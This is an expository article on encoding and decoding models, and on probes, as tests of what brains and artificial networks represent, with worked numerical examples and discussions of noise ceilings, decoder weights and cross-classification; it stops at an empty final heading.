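# Encoding models and decoding models as tests of what a neural system represents

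## Predicting responses and predicting stimuli

Encoding models and decoding models are statistical tools for finding out what a neural system represents. An encoding model predicts neural responses from a description of the stimulus, while a decoding model uses the responses to predict something about the stimulus or the task. Neuroscientists fit both to brain recordings, and researchers who study artificial neural networks fit them to activations, the values of a network's units as it processes an input. The two kinds of model support different conclusions, though it is easy to treat their results as interchangeable because both mostly use linear regression.

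The argument over the two directions began in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal tied to blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. The standard analysis tested one voxel at a time for a difference between conditions, which, according to *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging*, is better at showing where something happens than how. Physiologists using electrodes had already gone further. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, had described which image features, such as the orientation of an edge, drive a given neuron in visual cortex. In 2003 Cox and Savoy trained classifiers to tell from the pattern across many voxels whether a person was looking at a bird, a teapot or a garden gnome. Such studies soon became ubiquitous, and models that predict single voxels spread a few years later. Naselaris, Kay and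 colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, then objected that researchers often confused the two operations, and argued that encoding has more to offer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that in artificial networks, too, studying how single units respond to particular inputs often fails to explain how the whole system computes. They recommend borrowing methods from neuroscientists, who met this difficulty earlier.

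### One experiment, two regressions

In an experiment with K conditions (such as images, sounds, movements or sentences), a researcher records from P channels, which may be neurons, electrodes, voxels or network units. In the notation of Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, the responses form a matrix U with K rows and P columns. Each row is an activity pattern, the response of all channels to one condition. Each column is an activity profile, the response of one channel across all conditions. U contains the true responses, whereas a brain recording measures U plus noise, usually in several separate runs.

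The hypothesis about what the system represents enters as a second matrix, M, with one row per condition and Q columns, one for each feature. The features together make up a feature space. The encoding model is then

U = MW,

where W holds one weight for every pairing of a feature with a channel. For the decoding model, the researcher picks one variable f, with a value for each condition, and looks for a list of channel weights v such that

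f = Uv.

A made-up case with four images, two features and three voxels shows both at work.

| Image | Cat (feature) | Brightness (feature) | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Dark cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Dark dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activity pattern for the bright cat is (2, 1, 4), and the activity profile of voxel 3 is (4, 1, 3, 0). The encoding weights for voxel 3 are 1 for cat and 3 for brightness, and they reproduce its profile exactly. A decoder can recover "cat" by halving the activity of voxel 1. If the scanner had missed voxel 1, the decoder could still recover "cat" without error by subtracting three times voxel 2 from voxel 3. Voxel 2 does not distinguish cats from dogs, but it gets a large weight because subtracting it removes the effect of brightness from voxel 3.

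With real data, least squares estimates the weights as Ŵ = (MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀU for encoding and v̂ = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀf for decoding. The formulas differ only in which side supplies the predictors, but this affects what the weights mean. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) explains that the encoding fit corrects for correlations among the stimulus features, and the decoding fit for correlations among the channels. If there are more predictors than conditions, the inverse does not exist, and researchers add a penalty on large weights. The common choice, ridge regression, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. This is equivalent to using a weight prior, in this case the assumption that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero.

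Actual feature spaces have many more than two columns. In 2008 Kendrick Kay and coworkers showed people a long series of grey-scale photographs and described each photograph by the output of many Gabor wavelets, small striped filters that differ in position, orientation and stripe width. The step from pixels to wavelets was nonlinear, the same for every voxel, and fixed in advance. They fitted only the linear regression from wavelets to each voxel's response, and the resulting models predicted responses to photographs not used in the fit. Naselaris and colleagues call such a description a linearizing feature space, because after the nonlinear step only a linear relation is left to estimate. In the same terms, Cox and Savoy's features were category labels, and their classifiers supplied a linear map from voxels to labels. The two-stage method remains common for models of visual cortex, as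 *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* describes.

When the stimulus is continuous, such as a story or a film, each row stands for a moment. Because the brain responds with a delay, an encoding model includes earlier values of the features, and a decoding model uses later activity to estimate what the person heard or saw.

The terms "encoder" and "decoder" have several meanings. In machine learning, an encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into an internal code, and a decoder is the part that turns such a code into an output. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses an image with its encoder and rebuilds it with its decoder. The encoding and decoding models in this literature are regressions that a researcher fits from outside the system, which would run the same without them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding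 and decoding models*, add another sense, in which the encoder is all the brain's processing up to the region under study and the decoder is all the processing after it, so the boundary depends on the region the researcher picks. Some writers prefer "forward" and "backward" models, but Holdgraf and colleagues advise against these terms because in a study of movement the neural activity comes first and the decoded variable follows from it.

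Researchers who study artificial neural networks usually call a decoding model a "probe". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines the term more broadly, as any supervised model that maps between a system's activations and independently defined features, in either direction. By its account, the vast majority of probes predict features from activations, and "probe" alone usually means this kind. An encoding probe instead predicts activations from features.

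### Scores on held-out data

A regression with enough weights can fit its training data even where no relation exists, so researchers fit the weights on one part of the data and score the predictions on another. In cross-validation, they split the data into subsets, usually between five and ten, fit the model on all but one, predict the remaining one, and repeat until every subset has served as the test. They choose the strength of the ridge penalty through a second round of splitting within the training data, because tuning it on the test data would inflate the score. Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other, including in their noise, so Holdgraf and colleagues keep each trial or stretch of time entirely in either the training set or the test set.

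The held-out data determine how general a claim the test can support. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, new measurements of the same conditions are enough when those conditions make up the whole domain, as with the five fingers in a study of motor cortex. A model meant to hold for natural images in general has to predict responses to images that were not in the training set. Predicting responses to images from a different population, such as drawings after training on photographs, is harder still.

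The usual score for a continuous prediction is the coefficient of determination, R², or explained variance:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a measured value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the measured values. Perfect prediction gives 1, and a model that always guesses the mean gives 0. On held-out data R² can fall below zero, which means that guessing the mean would have been better. Many studies report the correlation between prediction and measurement instead, and this is more lenient, since it ignores errors of scale. If a model predicted (8, 2, 6, 0) for voxel 3 in the table, double the true profile, the correlation would be a perfect 1 and R² would be −1.6. For decoders that output a category, the score is typically the percentage correct, against the rate that guessing would achieve. When the categories are of unequal size, the fair baseline is to name the commonest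 one every time.

The decoding score measures whether the variable can be recovered, whatever else the channels respond to, while the encoding score measures how much of the response the features explain and is lowered by every relevant feature the hypothesis omits. In the table, a decoder recovers "cat" without error from voxels 2 and 3, but an encoding model with only "cat" and a constant term explains 10 percent of the variance of voxel 3, because brightness accounts for the rest.

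Noise lowers it too. Some of the variation in a brain recording has nothing to do with the stimulus, and no model of the stimulus can predict it. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach on the data at hand. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it, for responses averaged over n repetitions, as the correlation

√( σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²/n) ),

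where σₛ² is the variance of the true response across conditions and σₙ² the noise variance of one repetition. Voxel 3 has a true variance of 2.5. If the noise variance were 10, the ceiling for a single presentation would be a correlation of 0.45, or an R² of 0.2. Averaging 16 presentations would raise it to 0.89, or an R² of 0.8.

In practice nobody knows the true response, so researchers estimate the ceiling from repetitions. One method splits the repetitions into halves, correlates the two averages, and corrects for each half having fewer repetitions than the whole. The resulting reliability is the upper bound on the explainable variance, and its square root is the upper bound on the correlation. Maier and colleagues cite 2025 work by van Bree and others, which found that researchers often treat the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation. With the 16 presentations above,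 this mistake would put the ceiling at 0.8 instead of 0.89 and make a mediocre model look better than it is.

*TRIBE* (2025), short for "trimodal brain encoder", is an encoding model of fMRI responses to films. Its correlation with the recordings, divided by the highest achievable correlation, averages 0.54 across brain areas. The accompanying text equates this with 54 percent of the explainable variance, but the ratio must be squared to give a share of variance. Squaring 0.54 gives about 0.29, so the model accounts for closer to 30 percent.

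Even the correct formula depends on a good estimate of the noise ceiling. Maier and colleagues derived what the common estimators compute and found that the existing methods put the ceiling too low, each in different settings. One method estimates noise from the variance across trials. If the "trials" are different people, it treats stable differences between their brains as noise, although a model fitted to each person could have predicted them. Dividing by a ceiling that is too low makes a model look more complete than it is. The problem mostly doesn't arise for artificial networks, because the same input ordinarily produces the same activations.

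### Presence, format and use

Researchers who say that a brain region or a network layer "represents" something may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the neural activity. Held-out prediction above chance establishes this, and Naselaris and colleagues see very little difference between encoding and decoding models for this purpose. But even the retina contains information about whether a picture shows a face or a house, because the rest of the visual system has no other source for it. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear classifier could in principle extract the category from retinal activity, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the retina sorts pictures into faces and houses, since the classifier would have done the sorting.

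A claim about format is about how neural activity arranges information, which determines what a simple readout can extract and how strongly. To test such a claim, researchers have to restrict the map between activity and variable. Linear decoders are popular for this reason, and their success is commonly taken as a sign that information is explicit, meaning that a downstream neuron could read it directly. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte want to know the strength of every feature and the relations among features, as well as which variables can be decoded. They summarize these in the second-moment matrix, a table of inner products between activity patterns.

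The claim about use is that other parts of the system read the information and act on it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make this part of the definition of "representation", so the activity must serve to convey the information onward. Neither an encoding model nor a decoding model can show this by itself. For example, a linear probe might decode a sentence's tense almost perfectly from one layer of a language model even though no later layer uses that information. Decoding provides slightly better evidence when researchers compare the decoder's output with the subject's behavior on the same trials, but a region that only receives a copy of the relevant signal could also pass this test. Direct evidence comes from changing the activity and measuring the downstream effects.

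## What a successful decoder shows

The simplest decoders are linear classifiers, which sort responses into categories. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a small simulated example with two channels, here called voxels, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A person imagines moving one hand or the other, and each trial gives a pair of responses, (x₁, x₂). Voxel 1 averages 1.5 for one hand and −1.5 for the other, while voxel 2 averages 0 for both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in voxel 1 and 0.15 in voxel 2, with a covariance of −0.30, so when noise pushes one voxel up, it tends to push the other down.

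Training starts from trials with known labels. One standard method, linear discriminant analysis, estimates the average pattern for each hand, μ₊ and μ₋, and the noise covariance Σ, and sets the weights to

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here w is proportional to (1, 2). For each new trial, the classifier computes a decision variable, z = x₁ + 2x₂, and outputs "right" if z is positive and "left" if it is negative. The points where z = 0 form the boundary, a straight line perpendicular to w. With hundreds of voxels, the boundary is a flat surface in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The researcher then freezes the weights and scores the classifier on held-out trials.

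With these numbers, the classifier would classify about 99 percent of trials correctly, compared with 93 percent using voxel 1 alone. For example, if a right-hand trial produced the responses (−0.3, 0.8), voxel 1 alone would indicate the wrong hand, but z would be 1.3, which indicates the correct one.

### Evidence of information

If the responses were unrelated to the stimulus, no rule could beat chance on new trials except by luck. Held-out accuracy reliably above chance therefore shows that stimulus and response share mutual information. This is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent. The amount may be tiny. With two equally likely stimuli, there is 1 bit of uncertainty, and 60 percent accuracy guarantees only about 0.03 bits of information about the stimulus.

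An encoding model could establish the same fact, and so could a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether the average patterns differ. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain why decoding is often the better statistical choice. An encoding model that treats each voxel separately ignores the noise that voxels share, so it misses the gain from 93 to 99 percent in the example. The analysis of variance accounts for shared noise, but its p-values assume that the noise is normally distributed. When it isn't, as is often the case, the test may produce false positives more often than its stated error rate. Linear discriminant analysis also assumes normal noise, but only to place the boundary. If the assumption is wrong, the boundary is less accurate on held-out data, so the researcher is more likely to miss information than to find information that isn't there.

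*How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* attributes this advantage to running a different test, although many researchers describe it as greater statistical power. A decoder tests a whole region at once, whereas a voxel-by-voxel analysis runs a separate test at every location and has to correct for the number of tests. A successful decoder therefore does not show which voxels matter. It also does not show whether the region makes distinctions the experiment left out, so a region that discriminates faces from houses may or may not discriminate letters.

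Some decoders output a picture of what the person saw, which can reveal far more of the information in the brain activity than a choice between two labels. To make the pictures look better, researchers often restrict the output to images that resemble natural ones. Some of the detail comes from this restriction, so a sharp picture does not mean the brain region encodes everything in it.

### What a linear readout adds

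Success with a linear decoder also supports the limited claim that the information is in an explicit format. Roughly, a neuron adds up its inputs, each weighted by connection strength, and fires if the total is high enough. A linear classifier does the same when it computes z and compares it with zero. If the classifier succeeds, a downstream neuron with enough of the same inputs could read the variable in one step.

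Object recognition shows why the format matters. Cats appear in many postures, positions and lighting conditions, so they produce a large set of activity patterns, which *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* calls an object manifold. The retina already contains the information needed to distinguish cats from dogs, but its patterns for the two are so entangled that no flat boundary separates them. Later visual processing rearranges the patterns, and by inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the object recognition pathway, a weighted sum of neural activity is enough to distinguish many objects.

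Some evidence suggests that this kind of readout resembles what the brain does. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* cites earlier work in which weighted sums of IT responses accurately predicted how well people discriminate between objects in new images. However, such a match does not prove that the brain uses those particular sums.

Accuracy above chance also does not show that a flat boundary separates the categories. If a decoder gets 70 percent right, the remaining errors may come from noise, from recording too few neurons, or from a code that mixes the categories. In fMRI, the decoder reads voxels, whereas downstream neurons receive input from other neurons. If a voxel's signal is roughly a weighted sum of the neural activity inside it, then a weighted sum of voxels is also roughly a weighted sum of that activity, so a successful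 linear decoder implies that a linear readout of the neurons would work too. The reverse does not hold, because averaging within a voxel can remove differences that are present in the neurons' activity.

### New measurements, new exemplars and new domains

A decoder that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog would work in the retina as well as in IT, as long as it is tested on new measurements of the same two photographs. Its success shows only that the two photographs evoke different patterns. Using more photographs does not solve the problem if the same ones appear in training and test. With P channels, a linear classifier can generally separate up to P + 1 patterns into any two groups, so with 100 voxels it could learn an arbitrary division of 101 photographs.

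To show that a region separates cats from dogs, researchers have to train the decoder on some animals and test it on others. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* describes such a test with written words. The researchers showed 308 four-letter words and 308 invented ones to monkeys that had not been trained to read, and recorded from 510 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 277 in V4, an earlier visual area. They trained a linear decoder on some of the strings and tested it on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorizing individual strings.

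Passing this test doesn't show which features a decoder depends on, since cats and dogs differ in the shape of both their ears and their eyes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest training on natural photographs and testing on artificial images that contain only some of the distinguishing features. Other tests of this kind train a decoder on perception and test it on imagery, or train it at one moment after the stimulus and test it at another. Generalization is a stricter test than separability, because a decoder trained on all positions might find one boundary that separates two objects in every position, even if a boundary learned in one position fails in the next. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports separate tests of separability and generalization for groups of 6 to 96 neurons in each of four visual areas.

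What a decoder's success shows depends on which aspects of the test data are new. Poldrack and coworkers pooled eight imaging studies and used a decoder to predict which of 22 mental processes were at work in people left out of the training data. But the test scans came from the same experimental protocols as the training scans, and *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* points out that the decoder may have detected the protocols instead of the mental processes.

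### False invariance in pooled signals

Cross-classification means training a decoder in one context and testing it in another. Researchers have taken success as evidence that the brain represents, for example, an object's category regardless of its position, or a word's meaning regardless of the language. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, tried the method on primary visual cortex (V1), where earlier physiology had already shown that position is not represented independently of orientation. Most neurons there prefer a certain orientation as well as a certain position, so different neurons signal the position when the orientation changes.

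Five people looked at striped patches in four orientations and four positions while they performed a task at the center of the screen. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the top-right position from the bottom-left one using a single orientation, then tested it on all four. They repeated this for each person and each training orientation. In all 20 analyses, the classifier performed far above chance at the orientations it had not been trained on (p < .001), which on the usual reading would mean that V1 represents position independently of orientation.

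This happens because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. Preferred position changes gradually across V1, on about the scale of a voxel, but preferred orientation changes within a fraction of a millimeter. Each voxel therefore contains similar numbers of neurons for every orientation. When the stripes rotate, one set of neurons stops responding and another starts, so the voxel's total activity stays about the same.

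The reverse analysis, in which the classifier decoded orientation and the position changed, gave weaker evidence. The classifier could decode orientation at the trained position in eight analyses, and in two of them it also worked elsewhere. Two of eight is more than the 5 percent expected by chance, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .051).

Soto and Narasiwodeyar also tried to estimate how common the problem is. In one simulation, ten groups of neurons encode a variable in one context and ten different groups encode it in the other, so each voxel has 20 weights. For four stimuli to produce the same signal in both contexts, the weights must satisfy four equations, which leaves 16 of the 20 dimensions free. They conclude that a large majority of possible measurements would produce false invariance. This doesn't follow, because a 16-dimensional subspace takes up none of the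 volume of a 20-dimensional space, just as a flat sheet takes up none of the volume of a room. Weights chosen at random would almost never satisfy the equations exactly. A second simulation gives better evidence that the problem is common. It has two separate populations of neurons with similar tuning, each active in only one context. Cross-classification indicated invariance almost every time when voxels sampled the two populations in nearly the same proportions, and in about 30 percent of runs even when the proportions differed greatly.

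The proposed remedy is to test for differences as well. Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018), in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*, had defined the ideal case, in which neural responses to one property, such as position, have the same distribution for every value of another, such as orientation. The output z of any fixed decoder must then also have the same distribution for every value. A change in the distribution of z is therefore evidence against invariance, but a lack of change could be an effect of pooling. In the V1 data, comparing the distributions of z revealed differences in 17 of the 20 position analyses, while comparing accuracies revealed none because accuracy was close to perfect throughout.

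Under Soto and Narasiwodeyar's rules, a researcher may infer tolerance to context only if cross-classification succeeds and the test for differences is not significant. If both tests are significant, as for position in V1, the result is inconclusive. An inference of tolerance therefore depends on the second test being sensitive enough to detect a difference.

Cross-classification still shows something about format in such cases. If voxels add up neural activity, then a single weighted sum of V1 neurons indicates position at every orientation, and a downstream neuron could use that sum. But cross-classification does not show that the same neurons carry the signal at each orientation.

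### From weights to activation patterns

In the example of the imagined hand movements, voxel 2 has twice the weight of voxel 1, although it responds identically to both hands. It would look like the more important location on a map of the weights. Its weight is large because it cancels noise in voxel 1, much as voxel 2 cancelled brightness in the earlier table of cats and dogs. Each unit of noise in voxel 2 comes with an average of −2 units in voxel 1 (−0.30 divided by 0.15), so adding twice voxel 2's signal to voxel 1's removes the predictable part of voxel 1's noise and reduces the variance from 1.02 to 0.42.

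Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general rule for two channels of this kind. If the informative channel has a weight of 1, the other has a weight of

−c · s₁/s₂,

where c is the correlation of their noise, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative and uninformative channels. The weight vanishes only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it grows as the uninformative channel becomes quieter. Statisticians call such a predictor a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good predictor of the disease still has to include age to correct for it.

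Informative voxels can also get zero weight. If two voxels carry the same signal, a penalty that favors few nonzero weights may arbitrarily keep one and discard the other. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on decoder weights could cut the wrong tissue and miss the intended target.

Their correction converts the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel expresses the decoded signal. For a single decoded variable it is

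a = Σₓw / Var(z),

where Σₓ is the covariance of the responses over all trials, including the difference between the conditions. Σₓw is also the covariance of each channel with z, so the formula amounts to a regression of every channel on the decoder's output. It turns the decoding model into an encoding model. In the example, Σₓ has entries of 3.27 and 0.15 on the diagonal and −0.30 elsewhere, so Σₓw is (2.67, 0). The variance of z is also 2.67, and the activation pattern is (1, 0), as it should be. With several decoded variables, the weights form a matrix W and the formula becomes A = ΣₓWΣ_z⁻¹, where Σ_z is the covariance of the outputs.

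Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was six times as strong as the signal. The decoder weights had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, depending on the penalty, while the activation patterns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99. The penalties improved the weights but did not make them reliable. Researchers now use activation patterns to check what a decoder depends on. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, for instance, uses them to check that the signals behind a decoder of imagined hand movements come from sensorimotor cortex.

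The quality of an activation pattern depends on the decoder, because any noise left in z also appears in the pattern. The pattern will also highlight channels that reflect another process that varies with the decoded one. For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the decoded variable, which a researcher could compute one channel at a time without a decoder. In the simulation, these covariances recovered the true pattern equally well.

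Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend interpreting a decoder's accuracy rather than its weights. A researcher can locate information by training a separate decoder on the small neighborhood around each voxel and mapping the accuracies, a method known as a searchlight. High accuracy at a voxel means that the neighborhood around it contains information, though the voxel itself may not.

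## Why predicting responses tests a format

A decoder can be accurate on new stimuli without showing which property of the stimuli the responses follow. Naselaris and Kay (2015), in *Resolving ambiguities of MVPA using explicit models of representation*, give the example of a linear classifier that predicts a film's genre from brain activity. (MVPA, or multivariate pattern analysis, is a common brain-imaging term for linear classification and related methods.) The voxels might represent genre, or they might follow visual energy, roughly the amount of contrast and movement on the screen, if some genres have more of it than others. Social interaction, humor and spoken language can also vary with genre, so a region that responded to any of these could produce the same result. *Decoding the Brain* argues more generally that decodability is a poor guide to what an activity pattern represents.

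Naselaris and Kay propose settling such cases by building an encoding model for each candidate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a voxel's response equals the visual energy of each clip. Two action clips have energies of 9 and 7, and two comedies have energies of 3 and 1. A decoder that labels a clip "action" whenever the response exceeds 5 classifies all four correctly. An encoding model with genre as its only feature predicts 8 for the action clips and 2 for the comedies. It explains 90 percent of the variance in the responses, while a model with visual energy as its feature explains all of it.

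A gap that small would be easy to miss in noisy data. It becomes obvious if the researcher adds a slow action clip with an energy of 2 and a frantic comedy clip with an energy of 8. In models refitted to all six clips, genre explains 10 percent of the variance and visual energy still explains 100 percent. But the original decoder also gets both new clips wrong. Encoding models resolve the ambiguity only if the stimuli separate the candidate features, and a decoder can also reveal the ambiguity with such stimuli.

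Naselaris and colleagues therefore recommend experiments whose stimuli can be described in many different ways. Randomly selected natural scenes, for example, differ in their edges, their categories and many properties in between. A conventional experiment compares a few fixed conditions, chosen to vary one set of labels. They concede that in such an experiment it makes little difference whether the researcher fits an encoding model or a linear classifier.

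### From a hypothesis to a prediction

Naselaris and colleagues start their argument for encoding by treating a hypothesis about a region as a rule for turning stimuli into features. They describe a feature space that lies between an input space and an activity space. The input space has one axis for every pixel, so each photograph is a point in it. The activity space has one axis for every voxel, so each activity pattern is a point in it. The rule for getting from pixels to features is nonlinear, because most of the brain's interesting computations are nonlinear. For instance, no weighted sum of pixel brightnesses can reliably indicate whether a photograph contains a cat.

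The researcher may fit only a linear map from the features to the responses. Naselaris and colleagues justify this by holding that the features a region represents should have the simplest possible relationship to its activity. A feature space is "linearizing" only for a particular region, since a weighted sum of the same features may predict responses in one visual area but not in the next. The linear restriction also prevents the regression from performing the computation that the hypothesis is supposed to explain, which was the problem with using a powerful nonlinear classifier on the retina.

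Kriegeskorte and Douglas also justify the linear map by how neural activity is measured. An electrode array samples some of the neurons in a region, and fMRI averages over many of them. A linear map can represent both sampling and averaging, so researchers do not need to match model units one by one to the recorded channels.

The premise allows neurons to be nonlinear. If a neuron's response levels off at high contrast, a model with contrast as its only feature will miss part of the response. The researcher can add a feature that levels off the same way, but the leveling off is then part of the hypothesis and has to be tested on new data.

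An encoding model has to predict responses to new stimuli because a good fit to the training data is not enough to test a format. A model with one feature per photograph, equal to 1 for that photograph and 0 for all others, would fit every average response in the training data exactly, but it could not predict the response to a new photograph.

The last premise is that if a model reaches the noise ceiling on new photographs, its features account for all the variation in the recorded responses that the photographs reliably cause. A model that scores below the ceiling either lacks some of the relevant features or had too little training data to estimate its weights well.

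Scoring models by how well they predict responses makes rival hypotheses easy to compare. For *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* (2009), Naselaris and coworkers fitted two models to every voxel, one with Gabor wavelets and one with a category label for each scene. The two models predicted about equally well overall, but the wavelet model did so in early visual areas and the category model in higher ones. Their scores are on the same scale because both measure how well a model predicts the same activity. Decoders would have produced a percentage correct for the categories and something like a correlation for the wavelets, which are hard to compare. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* describes a similar comparison, in which measures of an image's Fourier power (how much of its contrast is in coarse or fine detail)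 predicted V1 better and object categories predicted several higher areas better.

### One variable in two populations

An encoding score can reveal a difference in format that a decoder misses, as a small example without noise shows. A variable takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. In population A, every unit responds in proportion to the value. In population B, each unit responds to only one value.

| Value | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
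|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A linear decoder recovers the value perfectly from both. In A, it can simply read off the response of A1. In B, it computes

0 × B1 + 1 × B2 + 2 × B3 + 3 × B4,

which is also equal to the value in all four conditions. Decoding accuracy therefore gives no hint that the populations differ.

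The encoding model has the value x as its only feature, plus an intercept. It predicts A1 and A2 exactly, with slopes of 1 and 2, so it explains all the variance in A. For a unit in B with responses y, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(x − 1.5)y / Σ(x − 1.5)²,

where 1.5 is the mean of the four values. The denominator is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. For B1, only the condition with value 0 contributes to the numerator, so the slope is −1.5/5 = −0.3. The mean response is 0.25, and the predictions for the four values are 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, while the actual responses are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The squared errors add up to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.30. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.75, so the model explains 1 − 0.30/0.75, or 60 percent, of the variance of B1. The same steps for the other units give:

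| Unit | Slope | Squared error | Total squared deviation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 60% |
| B2 | −0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 7% |
| B3 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 7% |
| B4 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 60% |
| All of B | | 2.00 | 3.00 | 33% |

As in the table of cats and dogs, the decoder can ignore whatever else the units do, but the encoding model cannot. The responses of B vary equally in three independent directions of the activity space, and the value accounts for only one of them. The responses of A vary in a single direction. (The second-moment matrices of the two populations record the same difference.)

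With noisy data, the researcher also has to know the noise ceiling. A raw score of 33 percent could come from population B recorded without noise, in which case the model misses two thirds of the explainable variance. The same score could come from population A recorded with noise that has twice the variance of the signal, even though the model explains all the variance it can.

### Identifying photographs from brain activity

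Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) had already run this kind of test in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, using the Gabor wavelets described earlier. The two subjects were Kay and Naselaris. The researchers recorded responses in V1, V2 and V3. They fitted the models on responses to 1,750 photographs, each shown twice, and tested them on responses to 120 new photographs, each shown 13 times. Each photograph flashed on and off for one second, followed by three seconds of plain grey.

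The nonlinear step combined the outputs of paired wavelets that were identical except for a quarter-cycle offset in their stripes. The model squared the two outputs, added them and took the square root, so outputs of 3 and 4 gave a "contrast energy" of 5. This energy measures the strength of stripes with a particular width and orientation at a particular place, but it changes little if the stripes shift slightly. The model predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of these energies plus a constant.

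The researchers tested the models by using them to predict the activity pattern that each of the 120 new photographs would evoke across 500 voxels. They then compared each measured pattern with all 120 predictions and picked the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with it. This identified the right photograph 92 percent of the time for one person and 72 percent for the other, compared with 0.8 percent for guessing. When they used the response to a single presentation instead of the average of 13, the rates were 51 and 32 percent. The estimated noise ceilings suggested that the difference between the two people came from the noise in their recordings.

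For the first person, increasing the number of candidate photographs from 100 to 1,000 lowered the identification rate only from 92 to 82 percent. About two months later, the same models identified 82 percent of 120 new photographs for that person, and more than a year later they identified all 12 in a smaller set. In many errors, the chosen photograph looked similar to the right one.

A classifier trained on labels for the first 1,750 photographs could not have done this, because it would have had no label for a new one. The encoding models could predict the response to any photograph from its contrast energies. The result is good evidence that the wavelet features capture something general about these areas.

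However, a high identification rate does not mean that the features explain most of the response, because the prediction for the right photograph only has to match the response better than the predictions for the others do. If the 500 voxels were independent, unrelated patterns would typically have correlations within about 0.05 of zero, so a correlation of 0.3 could be enough to pick out the right photograph, even though it corresponds to only 9 percent of the variance. To judge how complete the wavelet description is, a researcher would have to look at the share of explainable variance it accounts for.

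Kay and colleagues also tested a rival feature space. Neighboring points in early visual cortex respond to neighboring points in the image, so a model might be able to identify photographs from their layout of light and dark alone. The researchers fitted a model that included the position and size of each voxel's receptive field (the part of the image it responds to) but not orientation or stripe width. They estimated that the identification rate would fall to 10 percent with about 126,000 candidate photographs for this model and about 3 billion for the full one. Both figures are extrapolated from sets of at most 1,000 photographs, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the full model was clearly better. In further tests, stripe width contributed more than orientation.

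The wavelet model predicted responses in V4 poorly. The linear restriction is useful partly because it can expose such failures. V4 receives much of its input from the areas where the model succeeded, so a sufficiently flexible map from wavelets to V4 might have hidden the difference between V4 and those areas. But noise can also lower a raw score, so only a comparison with the noise ceiling would show that wavelets are the wrong features for V4.

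The identification procedure is itself a decoder built from encoding models. Naselaris and colleagues generalize it with Bayes' theorem,

p(f | r) ∝ p(r | f) p(f),

where r is the measured activity pattern and f the features of the stimulus. The encoding model, together with a description of the noise, gives p(r | f), the probability of the pattern given the features. The prior p(f) says how common those features are among the stimuli, and it has nothing to do with the brain. If all candidates are equally likely, the prior drops out and the best guess is the photograph that makes the measured pattern most probable. The linear discriminant for the imagined hand movements works in the same way. The average patterns for the two hands and the noise covariance form an encoding model, and Bayes' theorem with equal priors turns it into the classifier's weights.

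Naselaris and colleagues count this as the second advantage of encoding models, because the conversion is much harder in the other direction. To find the distribution p(f | r) from data, a researcher would have to collect all the stimuli that evoke a given activity pattern, and noise makes it hard to tell when two patterns are the same.

### What a complete description would require

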